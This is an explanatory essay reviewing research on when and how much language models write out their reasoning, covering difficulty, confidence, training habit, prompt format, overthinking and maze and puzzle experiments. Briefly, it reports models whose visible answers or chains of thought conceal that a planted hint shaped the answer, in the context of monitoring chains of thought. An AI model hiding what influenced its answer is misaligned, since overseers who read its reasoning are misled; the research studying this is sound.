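# What determines whether language models verbalise their reasoning

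## What verbalising means and the competing explanations

A large language model verbalises its reasoning when it writes that reasoning out as text, either in its visible reply or in a thinking block, a separate stretch of text before the reply. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can answer a question immediately or first write out some working, which researchers call a chain of thought. Reasoning models, which became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, do most of this working in the thinking block.

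Written reasoning takes time and computing power, so it matters whether models produce it where it helps. People can also check it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends automated monitors that scan chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but such monitors can only catch reasoning that the model writes down. Researchers still disagree about what makes a model write out its reasoning. The proposed explanations are the difficulty of the problem, some internal signal such as confidence, and habits that come from training and from the form of the prompt.

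### An easy question and a hard one

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The model reached the answer after 39 tokens but continued to 901, working through 13 solutions that included a check by subtraction and the use of Roman numerals. It also reasoned in writing on MATH500, a set of high-school competition questions, where a typical problem took about 2,400 tokens. That is less than three times as many as it used to add 2 and 3.

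Whether a model writes any reasoning and how much it writes are separate measurements. QwQ wrote reasoning on both questions, so only the amount varied. In models without a thinking block, whether they write any reasoning also varies, and instructions do not fully control it. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave one Qwen model a pre-algebra question about dividing 10 by two-thirds. When told to think step by step, it wrote 218 tokens and gave the right answer, 3/2. When told to give only the final answer without any working, it still wrote out its working, using 84 tokens in total. The second reply is a *requested answer*, meaning that the model is told to answer directly but can still write more. For a *forced answer*, the experimenters wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model at most 16 tokens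 later, and this time it got the question wrong.

A third measurement is whether the text states what influenced the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint that can change the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by an option the model had not chosen. If the model switches to that option and its chain of thought argues for it on the merits without mentioning the professor, the reader can't tell from the text that the hint influenced the answer.

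Findings about one of these behaviours need not hold for the others. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, acknowledged planted hints in 93.0% of its thinking blocks and 0.0% of its visible answers. These figures are rough because they come from keyword counts, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain. A study that measured only how much the model wrote would not detect the gap. Likewise, a study of length in a model that always opens a thinking block cannot show what makes a model start writing.

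### Why writing can help at all

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Results only move up the stack, so the model can return a finished result to the bottom layer only by writing it as a token and reading it in again. A model that has to answer with its next token can therefore carry out only a limited number of steps in a row, however long the problem is.

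A language model might be given a list of a thousand shuffles of five cups in a row and asked where each cup ends up. The order after each shuffle depends on the order before it. The model can write down the order after every shuffle, which takes a thousand easy steps, but if it answers at once, it has to work out the combined effect of all the shuffles in one pass through its layers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this precise in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They proved that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, answering directly, can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are those that fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. With *T* written steps, and an embedding size that grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of size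 *T* can. They also trained small transformers on tasks of this kind, including the shuffling problem. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but needed many layers or failed when they answered directly.

The number of steps also affects what a transformer can compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain of thought adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but adds more on inherently sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input length.

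These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not give the input size at which a particular model reaches its limit. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) comes closer by defining a measure of the longest computation a model can do between one readable token and the next. The upper bound for Google's Gemma 3 models ranges from 4,490 operations in the smallest to 11,662 in the largest. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that the measure is roughly proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer. But an "operation" here is something like one addition or multiplication, so these figures do not show how many shuffles Gemma can follow unaided.

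The gains from chain of thought were roughly where we would expect from the serial argument. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Asking for a chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points in symbolic reasoning, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where either the question or the reply contained an equals sign. These results are for models prompted to reason in 2024, before reasoning models were common.

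The points above concern what writing out reasoning makes possible. A model could still write out its reasoning when it has no need to, as QwQ did for 2 plus 3, or answer immediately when it should have written out its reasoning first.

### Difficulty, need and habit

The number 10,403 is the product of 101 and 103, though it looks prime. Anyone who tests it by dividing by the primes in order gets a remainder with each of the first 25 and none with the 26th, which is 101.

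*Intrinsic difficulty* is how hard a problem is by a measure that does not depend on the model, such as the 26 divisions here or the exam results of human students. *Model-relative difficulty* is how often a given model gets the problem wrong. If a model answers ten times and wrongly says "prime" in eight of them, the figure is 80%. The two can differ. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when the model could solve them comfortably.

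Model-relative difficulty also depends on whether the model may write out its reasoning. Say our model is right 20% of the time when it answers at once and 95% of the time when it writes out the divisions. The 75-point difference is the *necessity* of written reasoning for that problem. The 20% should be measured by forcing the model to answer immediately, because a model that is only asked to do so may still write out its working. Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity from *propensity*, the model's tendency to write out reasoning whether or not it needs to. A model that writes out its reasoning for 2 plus 3 shows high propensity on a problem with almost no necessity.

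A hard problem does not always need written reasoning. For example, a model may find it hard to recall an obscure composer's birth year, but reasoning won't help if it doesn't know the fact. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off, and found that thinking had negligible benefit for knowledge recall at every level of difficulty. Answering a hard recall question immediately is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that a model failed to notice the difficulty.

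### Signals inside the model

*Confidence* is a model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and researchers measure it in three ways. They can take the probability that the model assigns to its answer, such as 0.95 for "prime". They can ask the model how confident it is, and it might reply "95 out of 100". Or they can look for the estimate in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each token.

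*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 95% of the answers it rates at 95% confidence are correct. Models can be badly calibrated. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that Gemma 4 31B gave itself 100 out of 100 on more than 98% of its answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark on which the four models compared scored between 29% and 49%. Measures of confidence also differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, output probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80 and the models' own statements scored 0.51 to 0.68. A study may therefore find confidence unrelated to reasoning only because it used the weaker measure.

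A *commitment signal* would instead be an internal state that pushes the model to settle on an answer now. A model that stops testing divisors at 41 and declares 10,403 prime, while giving that answer a probability of only 0.6, would be behaving as if it had such a signal. Kumaran offers partial support. After each answer, the models chose whether to stand by it or say "I don't know", and their stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This suggests a state tied to standing by an answer, but it doesn't show whether that state also cuts reasoning short, since the models had already answered. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses "commit" differently, for the moment when a model's preference among the possible answers becomes stable, whether or not the preferred answer is right.

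To find such signals, researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to extract one piece of information from a model's activations. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models. The probes predicted human-rated difficulty well, with a correlation of about 0.88 on competition mathematics, but predicted difficulty for the models themselves much less well. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

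*Steering* addresses that by changing the activations while the model runs. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, averaged the activations at points where a model reported high confidence, did the same for low confidence, and subtracted:

*v* = mean(high-confidence activations) − mean(low-confidence activations)

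Adding *v* partway through the reasoning shortened it by about 1,300 tokens on average, and subtracting *v* lengthened it by about 2,500.

The same study bears on whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Reasoning is *load-bearing* if it constrains the answer, and *decorative* if someone could alter it without changing the answer. In 84% to 89% of the chains of thought that Cheng and colleagues sampled, the model proposed only one distinct answer, though it proposed that answer five to nine times on average. The repetition looks decorative, but a check that finds no mistake may still have been worth making. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a more direct test, which is to insert an error into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

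### Three explanations

1. Difficulty drives writing. Prediction: among questions on which the model is equally confident, the harder ones still get more written reasoning.

2. An internal signal of confidence or commitment drives writing, and the signal may be wrong about the difficulty. Prediction: change the signal inside the model and the amount of writing changes, though the question stays the same.

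3. Training habit and prompt format drive writing. Prediction: reword the request, or train the model on different examples, and the writing changes even where difficulty and confidence have not.

The prime-number question distinguishes the first two explanations. A model might usually get 10,403 wrong when it answers at once, yet have 95% internal confidence in "prime". If difficulty determines whether it writes out its reasoning, it should start testing divisors. If confidence does, it should answer "prime" with no written reasoning, even though the question is hard for it.

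Each explanation has some early support. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds longer thinking on harder questions, as the difficulty explanation predicts. It also finds that when a model attempts the same question repeatedly, the correct attempts tend to be shorter. Difficulty cannot explain this, because the question is the same each time, but a signal that varies between attempts could. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that replies to questions neither of its models could answer were sometimes shorter than replies to hard questions that one of them could answer, as we would expect if the models did not always recognise the difficulty.

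*Think How to Think* (2025) provides evidence for habit by comparing a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a conventional model of the same size. The reasoning model's responses were about four times as long on both easy and hard mathematics, while the gain in accuracy was 5.3% on the easy set and 22.4% on the hard one. This constant ratio is weaker evidence against difficulty than it seems, because both models could still write more on harder problems. Chen and colleagues found that between elementary word problems and MATH500, token counts rose a little more than threefold for both Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a conventional model (166 to 553), and QwQ, a reasoning model (742 to 2,408). QwQ wrote more than four times as much as Llama on both sets, and about three and a half times as much on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems of intermediate difficulty. The two models differ in more than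 their reasoning training, but the pattern suggests that training sets the general length of responses and difficulty scales it.

The explanations apply less clearly to the third behaviour, whether the text states what influenced the answer. When an answer depends on long serial work, some of that work has to appear in the text, but a model can use a planted hint without mentioning it. GPT-OSS-120B's omission of hints from its visible answers looks more like habit, since the question was the same and the thinking block had usually just mentioned the hint.

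The explanations probably also combine. A harder problem may lower the model's confidence, and low confidence may lead it to write out its reasoning. Training and prompt format could then set the confidence threshold below which it writes. A model with a threshold of 80% would skip the divisions for 10,403, while one with a threshold of 99% would do them and might also write 901 tokens on 2 plus 3. If the explanations combine this way, a correlation between difficulty and length would fit all three, so the more informative experiments vary one factor and hold the others constant.

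## What models write when asked for the answer alone

If a model writes out its reasoning when asked for only the answer, something other than the request must have prompted it. Ariel and colleagues measured how often this happens in 36 models. Twenty-nine were open-weight (downloadable) models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with up to 35 billion parameters. Six others had between 8.9 billion and 675 billion parameters, and the last was Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship. The researchers switched off thinking mode in every model that had one, although this does not reliably stop such models from reasoning in the visible reply.

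Each model answered the same questions in three conditions: a chain of thought prompted by "Let's think step by step", a requested answer, and a forced answer. The requested and forced conditions used the same prompt and differed only in the opening that the researchers wrote for the model and the 16-token limit.

The questions came from GSM8K (all 1,319 test problems), MATH500 (the 398 problems with numeric answers) and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. The researchers held back a fourth set, HotpotQA, until they had finished the other analyses. Its questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Small changes to a prompt can affect accuracy, so the researchers ran every condition under 24 random templates, which varied the wording and layout but kept the question and the answer format fixed.

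### How much of the extra text is reasoning

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it is longer than 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. On average, the 29 open-weight models gave long answers to 43% of GSM8K questions, 43% of MATH500 questions and 32% of BIG-Bench Hard questions. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models on both mathematics sets, gave long answers to 76% of the questions in each.

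A reply can also exceed 16 tokens by restating the question. The researchers therefore had another language model, Claude Opus 5, check 2,525 of the requested answers for reasoning, defined as at least one step towards the answer that was not already in the question. It found reasoning in at most 1% of short answers, but in 63% of long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Two human raters agreed with Claude Opus 5 about as well as they agreed with each other.

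Models wrote out reasoning in an estimated quarter or slightly more of all requested answers on the mathematics sets and about one in seven on BIG-Bench Hard. These estimates multiply the share of answers that were long by the share of long answers that contained reasoning. Counting every long answer as reasoning would give 43% and 32%. The lower rates are still high for models that had just been told to leave out their working. The correction doesn't change the rates for Qwen4-Max, because all 80 of its long answers in the judge's sample contained a reasoning step.

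Length is a much worse guide to whether an answer contains reasoning on HotpotQA, where many answers are long names. Only 20% of the HotpotQA answers over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step.

Even genuine reasoning may come too late to affect the answer. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a problem about how much water is left in a mixture of orange and pineapple drinks. The model opened with the wrong answer, "16 liters". It then worked through the problem and reached the correct figure of 15, but ended by reaffirming its original answer. Answering before reasoning seems to be uncommon in the larger experiment. When Ariel and colleagues counted tokens only up to the first complete answer, the share of replies counted as long fell only from 43.5% to 39.3% on GSM8K and from 42.4% to 40.6%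 on MATH500, so the extra text in most long replies came before the answer.

### Harder questions get more long answers

Ariel and colleagues scored each question's difficulty for a given model as the percentage of the other models' forced answers that were wrong. They then tested whether each model's requested answers were more likely to be long on questions with higher scores.

Harder questions made models somewhat more likely to write a long answer, even when the prompt asked for the answer alone. Every 10 points of difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer (the chance of a long answer divided by the chance of a short one) by 1.11 on both GSM8K (95% interval 1.06 to 1.15) and MATH500 (1.06 to 1.17), and by 1.07 on BIG-Bench Hard. The odds rose with difficulty in 23 of 28 models on GSM8K and 22 of 29 on MATH500.

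The score leaves out the model's own results on the question, so it will be wrong for a model that easily solves a problem most others fail, or the reverse. Errors like this usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so the link with model-relative difficulty could be stronger than 1.11.

The score also cannot distinguish hard questions from ones that just take several steps, so it partly measures how much a question needs written reasoning. When forced to give the answer alone, the median open-weight model got 25.9% of GSM8K and 22.3% of MATH500 right, so the two sets look almost equally difficult by this measure. With a chain of thought, the median model got 91.9% and 77.2%. Many GSM8K problems evidently score as difficult only because the model can't write out the steps.

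The researchers did not measure confidence, so the odds ratio cannot show whether harder questions lead models to write more than the answer by lowering their confidence or in some other way.

Difficulty is also a poor explanation for how some of the six additional models behaved on different benchmarks. Ministral 3 8B gave long answers to 0.5% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH500 questions, as we would expect if it wrote more on harder problems. But Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave long answers to 41% of GSM8K questions and 8% of MATH500 questions, even though it was less accurate on MATH500 both when forced and with a chain of thought.

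### Changing the request

The wording of the request had a large effect on how often the answers were long. When Ariel and colleagues removed the instruction about working from the GSM8K prompt, all the answers were long. When they used "Give only the final answer. Do not show any working under any circumstances.", 33% still were. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings they tried, so the rewording did not make the questions noticeably easier to answer immediately.

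Examples reduced long answers more than the flat prohibition did. Putting five GSM8K questions, with answers but no working, before the real one cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. The share fell in 28 of the 29 models.

We can compare this with the difficulty effect by working in odds. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of giving a long answer to some question, which is odds of 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. A question that scores 50 points higher on difficulty multiplies those odds by 1.11 five times over:

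0.67 × 1.11⁵ ≈ 1.12

Odds of 1.12 correspond to a probability of about 53%. The five examples cut the odds roughly 19-fold, from about 0.78 (0.437/0.563) to about 0.042 (0.040/0.960). The same cut would lower the chance on our 40% question to less than 4%. Even going from the bottom of the difficulty scale to the top multiplies the odds by only about 2.8.

Format and difficulty have no common unit, so these figures don't show that format matters several times as much as difficulty. The five examples are also an unusually direct intervention, since they demonstrate the exact behaviour being measured, whereas the difficulty figure depends on the spread of questions in GSM8K and on an imprecise score. The calculations differ too, because the 1.11 for difficulty compares questions within a model, while the 19 for format compares averages over models that started anywhere from 0% to 100%. Averaging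 over such different models generally changes an odds ratio.

The experiment shows that changing the format can nearly stop models from writing out their reasoning even when the questions stay the same, as the habit-and-format explanation predicts. It doesn't rule out confidence as a cause, because the examples might have made the models more confident as well as showing them what to write.

The examples also show that the text they removed had been useful. When the models were free to write more, the examples discouraged reasoning and lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points. When the answer was forced, which left no room for reasoning anyway, they raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

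### Yes-or-no questions, subjects and obedience

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models using a measure of reasoning that does not depend on length. GPT-5.5 judged whether the text around each answer contained an explicit step of inference. On a sample of these judgements, five human annotators agreed with it 98.8% of the time on average. When the prompt asked for the final answer "directly without any reasoning", 62% of replies to open-ended mathematics questions still contained such a step, compared with 5% for multiple-choice questions and 0.1% for yes-or-no questions.

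Those three groups came from different benchmarks, so they differed in subject matter as well as answer form. The researchers therefore rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions with numeric answers as open-ended and yes-or-no questions. One asks for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. The open-ended version asks this without the answer choices, and the yes-or-no version asks whether the area is 50. With its thinking mode off and no ban on reasoning, Qwen3-32B wrote out a step of inference for 90% of the open-ended versions, 87% of the multiple-choice versions and 37% of the yes-or-no versions.

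This is good evidence that the form of the question matters, but rewriting the questions may also have changed their difficulty. Accuracy was almost the same on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no versions (77.8% and 78.9%), but that doesn't show they were equally hard, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right.

The results by subject are harder to explain by difficulty, because Qwen3-32B reasoned more in the subject it found easier. On MMLU, where every question has four options, it wrote reasoning for 60% of science and mathematics questions and 4% of humanities questions. It was much more accurate in science and mathematics, even under the strict request, when it wrote almost no reasoning in either subject and got 84% of the science and mathematics questions right and 71% of the humanities questions.

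The results fit better with the idea that models show working when they need it. Going from the ordinary request to the strict one lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 7.3 points in science and mathematics and by 0.3 in the humanities, so it had been writing where writing helped. But a habit of showing working on anything that looks like a calculation would produce the same pattern, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

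Models also differ in whether they follow the instruction. Lei and colleagues found that under the strict request GPT-5.4 gave only the answer to 100% of GSM8K questions and 99.8% of questions from MATH, the larger set from which MATH500 is drawn. Its accuracy fell by 22.7 points on GSM8K and 28.5 points on MATH. This suggests that difficulty or low confidence is not enough to make a model write out its reasoning, since GPT-5.4 almost never broke the instruction, even on questions it got wrong.

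Model size does not explain which models comply when asked for the answer alone. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B never gave a bare answer, and its accuracy stayed at 90%. Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to 93% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 44%. The much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B almost never gave one.

In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT wrote out steps for most arithmetic problems without being asked. It did not do so for puzzles in which people repeatedly swap objects, although steps should help with such serial problems. ChatGPT solved 27.7% of these puzzles when given only the puzzle, and 58.9% when also told to think step by step. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on arithmetic questions paired with step-by-step instructions, but they could not check without access to the training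 data.

*How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT, given just the prompt "Calculate:", wrote out steps for long expressions and answered easy ones directly. I think the two results together suggest that ChatGPT had learned in training which kinds of question call for working, and that difficulty then affected whether it wrote out working for questions of those kinds.

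### What this does to the measured benefit of reasoning

Comparing a model's accuracy with a chain of thought to its accuracy on "direct" answers understates the benefit of the chain of thought if the model also reasons in its "direct" answers. Ariel and colleagues found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent such reasoning.

Qwen4-Max shows how much it can matter. On the 398 MATH500 questions, a chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced ones. Anyone who saw only the first figure would think that the model hardly needed written reasoning for competition mathematics, when in fact it had been reasoning all along. The gap also appeared on smaller samples of 100 questions from each benchmark:

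| Qwen4-Max | GSM8K | MATH500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long requested answers | 76% | 76% | 39% |
| Gain over requested answers (points) | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Gain over forced answers (points) | 6.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 |

A simple calculation accounts for most of the gap. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then only the short ones leave room for improvement, and

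gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − share of long answers) × gain over forced answers

Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the 398 questions, so the formula predicts 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the actual 2.7. The assumption is only roughly true. Across the open-weight models, long requested answers on MATH500 were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers to the same questions and 17.7% for forced answers.

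Some models reason in their requested answers far more than others, so the choice of baseline also affects comparisons between models. For about one pair of models in five, switching the baseline from requested to forced answers changed which model gained more from a chain of thought. On MATH500, larger models gained more in seven of eight model series with requested answers as the baseline, but in only four with forced answers.

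Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply comes closer to measuring whether the model needs written reasoning, but it can also change accuracy for reasons unrelated to reasoning. When asked for the answer alone, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote long replies to only 4% of MATH500 questions and got 36.2% right, compared with 50.7% when the researchers began its reply. For a model like this, subtracting forced accuracy from accuracy with written reasoning understates how much the reasoning improves accuracy over an ordinary short answer.

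The 16-token limit also restricts how much reasoning models can write. Lei and colleagues began replies with "The answer is" and an open answer box but let the models continue freely. Qwen3-4B then wrote reasoning outside the box in 99% of its replies to open-ended questions, and Qwen3-235B-A22B once put the whole calculation inside it ("170 + 23 - 20 - 13 = 160"). A sum that short could fit within 16 tokens, so even a capped answer may contain a little working.

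The large gains over forced answers also appear only on certain kinds of question. On HotpotQA, the median open-weight model gained only 0.7 points. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that free reasoning beat forced answers by just 1.9 points on forecasting questions. On 67% of the questions, the forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning.

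## Whether harder problems produce longer reasoning

Reasoning models open a thinking block for almost any question, so with them the measurement that varies is how much they write. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues gave four reasoning models 90 problems from the mathematics competitions AIME and HMMT. Each model attempted every problem 20 times. The researchers then divided the problems into three equal groups by how often that model had solved them, which is a measure of model-relative difficulty. All four models wrote more on the harder groups:

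| Average thinking tokens (thousands) | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 5.7 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5.3 | 13.3 | 15.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.4 | 15.6 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (670B) | 13.0 | 15.5 | 28.4 |

Failed attempts account for part of the rise, since they tend to be long and make up most of the hardest group. But correct attempts also got longer. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 4,900 tokens when it solved an easy problem and 14,400 when it solved a hard one. The figures for hard problems are probably too low, because they exclude attempts still unfinished at the limit of 32,768 tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, the models wrote 2 to 2.8 times as much on the hardest third as on the easiest.

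The pattern also appears outside mathematics. *m2sv* (2026) tests whether models can relate a map to a street-view photograph, and measures each question's difficulty by how long people took to answer it. Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on the questions that took people longer.

### Several attempts at one question

A model's shorter attempts at a question are more often right than its longer ones. Hassid and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% on competition problems when they kept only its shortest attempt at each, compared with 78.2% for a random attempt and 58.9% for the longest. For Llama-Nemotron, the gap between shortest and longest was 34.5 points. The exception was the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, where correct attempts were no shorter than wrong ones.

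The two findings are compatible because one compares different questions and the other compares attempts at a single question. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's wrong attempts at easy problems averaged 13,700 tokens, slightly fewer than its correct attempts at hard problems. A 14,000-token chain therefore suggests a wrong answer on an easy problem but is normal on a hard one.

Studies that pool all the questions can't show whether long reasoning causes errors or harder questions produce both longer reasoning and more errors. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), for instance, reports that on questions about what other people believe or intend, errors cluster among the longest replies, most of all on the most complex of three benchmarks.

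Hassid and colleagues also counted words that suggest a change of direction, such as "wait" and "alternatively". R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 95 of them in correct attempts at the competition problems and 352 in wrong ones. Among attempts of similar length, the correct ones still usually had fewer. In long attempts, the model has often abandoned several approaches.

Cutting reasoning short does not always help. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also compares attempts at the same question, and finds that length matters mainly on questions the model sometimes solves. On those questions, accuracy peaks at or just below the average length of a correct attempt and falls for shorter and longer attempts. Accuracy is high at nearly any length on easy questions and low at any length on the hardest.

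Training on short chains helped a little. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the shortest of ten chains for each question, and another copy on a random chain. The copy trained on the shortest chains used 5.8% fewer tokens on the competition problems and scored 57.9%, compared with 56.3% for the other copy.

These results make the table above harder to interpret. If changing direction makes a chain both longer and more likely to fail, a problem that often causes the model to change direction will count as hard for that model, whatever the problem itself requires. A measure of difficulty based only on the problem avoids this.

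### Mazes with an exact difficulty

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, a task whose difficulty can be measured exactly. Before giving a route, the model writes out a search for it in the format of A*, a standard algorithm.

A* keeps a list of cells that it could explore next. It gives each cell a score:

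score = steps taken from the start + estimated steps to the goal

The estimate is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. A cell 4 steps from the start with an estimated 10 to go scores 14, so A* explores it before a cell that scores 18. It then adds the neighbours of the explored cell to the list and repeats until it reaches the goal. Each time A* adds or explores a cell, it prints a line with the cell's coordinates and costs. The length of this trace is proportional to the number of operations, which Palod and colleagues used to measure the difficulty of the maze.

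They generated 500,000 training mazes with Wilson's algorithm, which carves random corridors that never form a loop, and ran A* on each. They trained a model of about 380 million parameters from random weights, so it had seen no other text. It learned to write A*'s search trace and then the route, and solved 80% of new mazes of the same kind.

The researchers then gave it 100 grids with no walls. It found a valid route on only 5. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit without giving a route.

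In a companion paper, *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.40 between the length of the model's traces and the length of the real A* traces on new Wilson mazes. The correlation was only 0.02 on mazes made by scattering walls at random, which can contain loops.

The Pearson correlation of 0.40 understates the link between difficulty and trace length on familiar mazes. It measures how well the points fit a straight line, and a few very long traces can lower it. The rank correlation, which measures only whether harder mazes get longer traces, was 0.98 on the familiar Wilson mazes, so length ordered them almost perfectly by difficulty. It was 0.02 on the unfamiliar scattered mazes, where length gave almost no information about difficulty.

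### Familiarity as a rival to difficulty

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training examples, not on how much computation the problem takes. If large models work the same way, they write more on hard competition problems because those problems are unusual. This is hard to rule out with ordinary benchmarks, since hard problems are probably also rarer in the training data.

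The maze results better support the weaker claim that trace length follows difficulty only on familiar problems. On the scattered mazes, length varied without any relation to difficulty, whereas if unfamiliarity itself set the length, we would expect traces to get steadily longer as mazes became less familiar.

Even the weaker claim is uncertain, because the model solved none of the 1,000 scattered mazes where the correlation disappeared. We can't tell whether the correlation disappeared because the mazes were unfamiliar or because the model was failing. Mazes generated by another method, depth-first search, would be a fairer test, because the model never trained on them either but solved 54% of them.

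It is also unclear how far findings from a maze model apply to reasoning models. The model that Palod and colleagues tested learned to copy A* traces whose length matched the difficulty by construction, so the rank correlation of 0.98 mainly shows that it copied them well. Unlike DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, it was not trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. A model trained that way could learn to write more on hard problems because doing so earns more reward.

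Another reason not to treat length as a measure of work is that a long trace does not have to contain a computation about the problem. In a further experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues paired each training maze with the A* trace of a different maze. A model trained on these mismatched traces solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, even though its traces were never valid searches of the maze it was solving. The model trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and a model trained on routes alone solved 10.0%.

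### Shorter reasoning on the hardest puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested large reasoning models on four puzzles that they could gradually make harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

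As the puzzles grew, the models used more thinking tokens until about the size at which accuracy fell to zero. Beyond that they used fewer, although most were well short of their 64,000-token limit. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Reasoning gets shorter on the hardest puzzles, although a simple version of the difficulty explanation predicts that it should be longest there. The drop would fit an internal signal that the answer is out of reach, and would also fit a trained habit of keeping responses to a reasonable length. The best-known reply to the finding proposed something close to the second explanation.

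Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argues that the models were hitting their output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, the list of moves for 12 disks takes 10 × (2¹² − 1) = 40,950 tokens, and the list for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000 available. One model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". But the list for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen attributes this to models cutting long solutions short well before they have to.

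That may explain some of the drop in length, but it doesn't explain the wrong moves. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight disks the first illegal or mistaken move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. In a small number of trials, their programs were mostly right and took under 5,000 tokens, which shows that the models knew the method. But writing a famous recursive program is a different task from tracking disks through hundreds of moves, and it takes much less writing.

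Lawsen's other main objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the original paper had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases and noted that most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves to solve.

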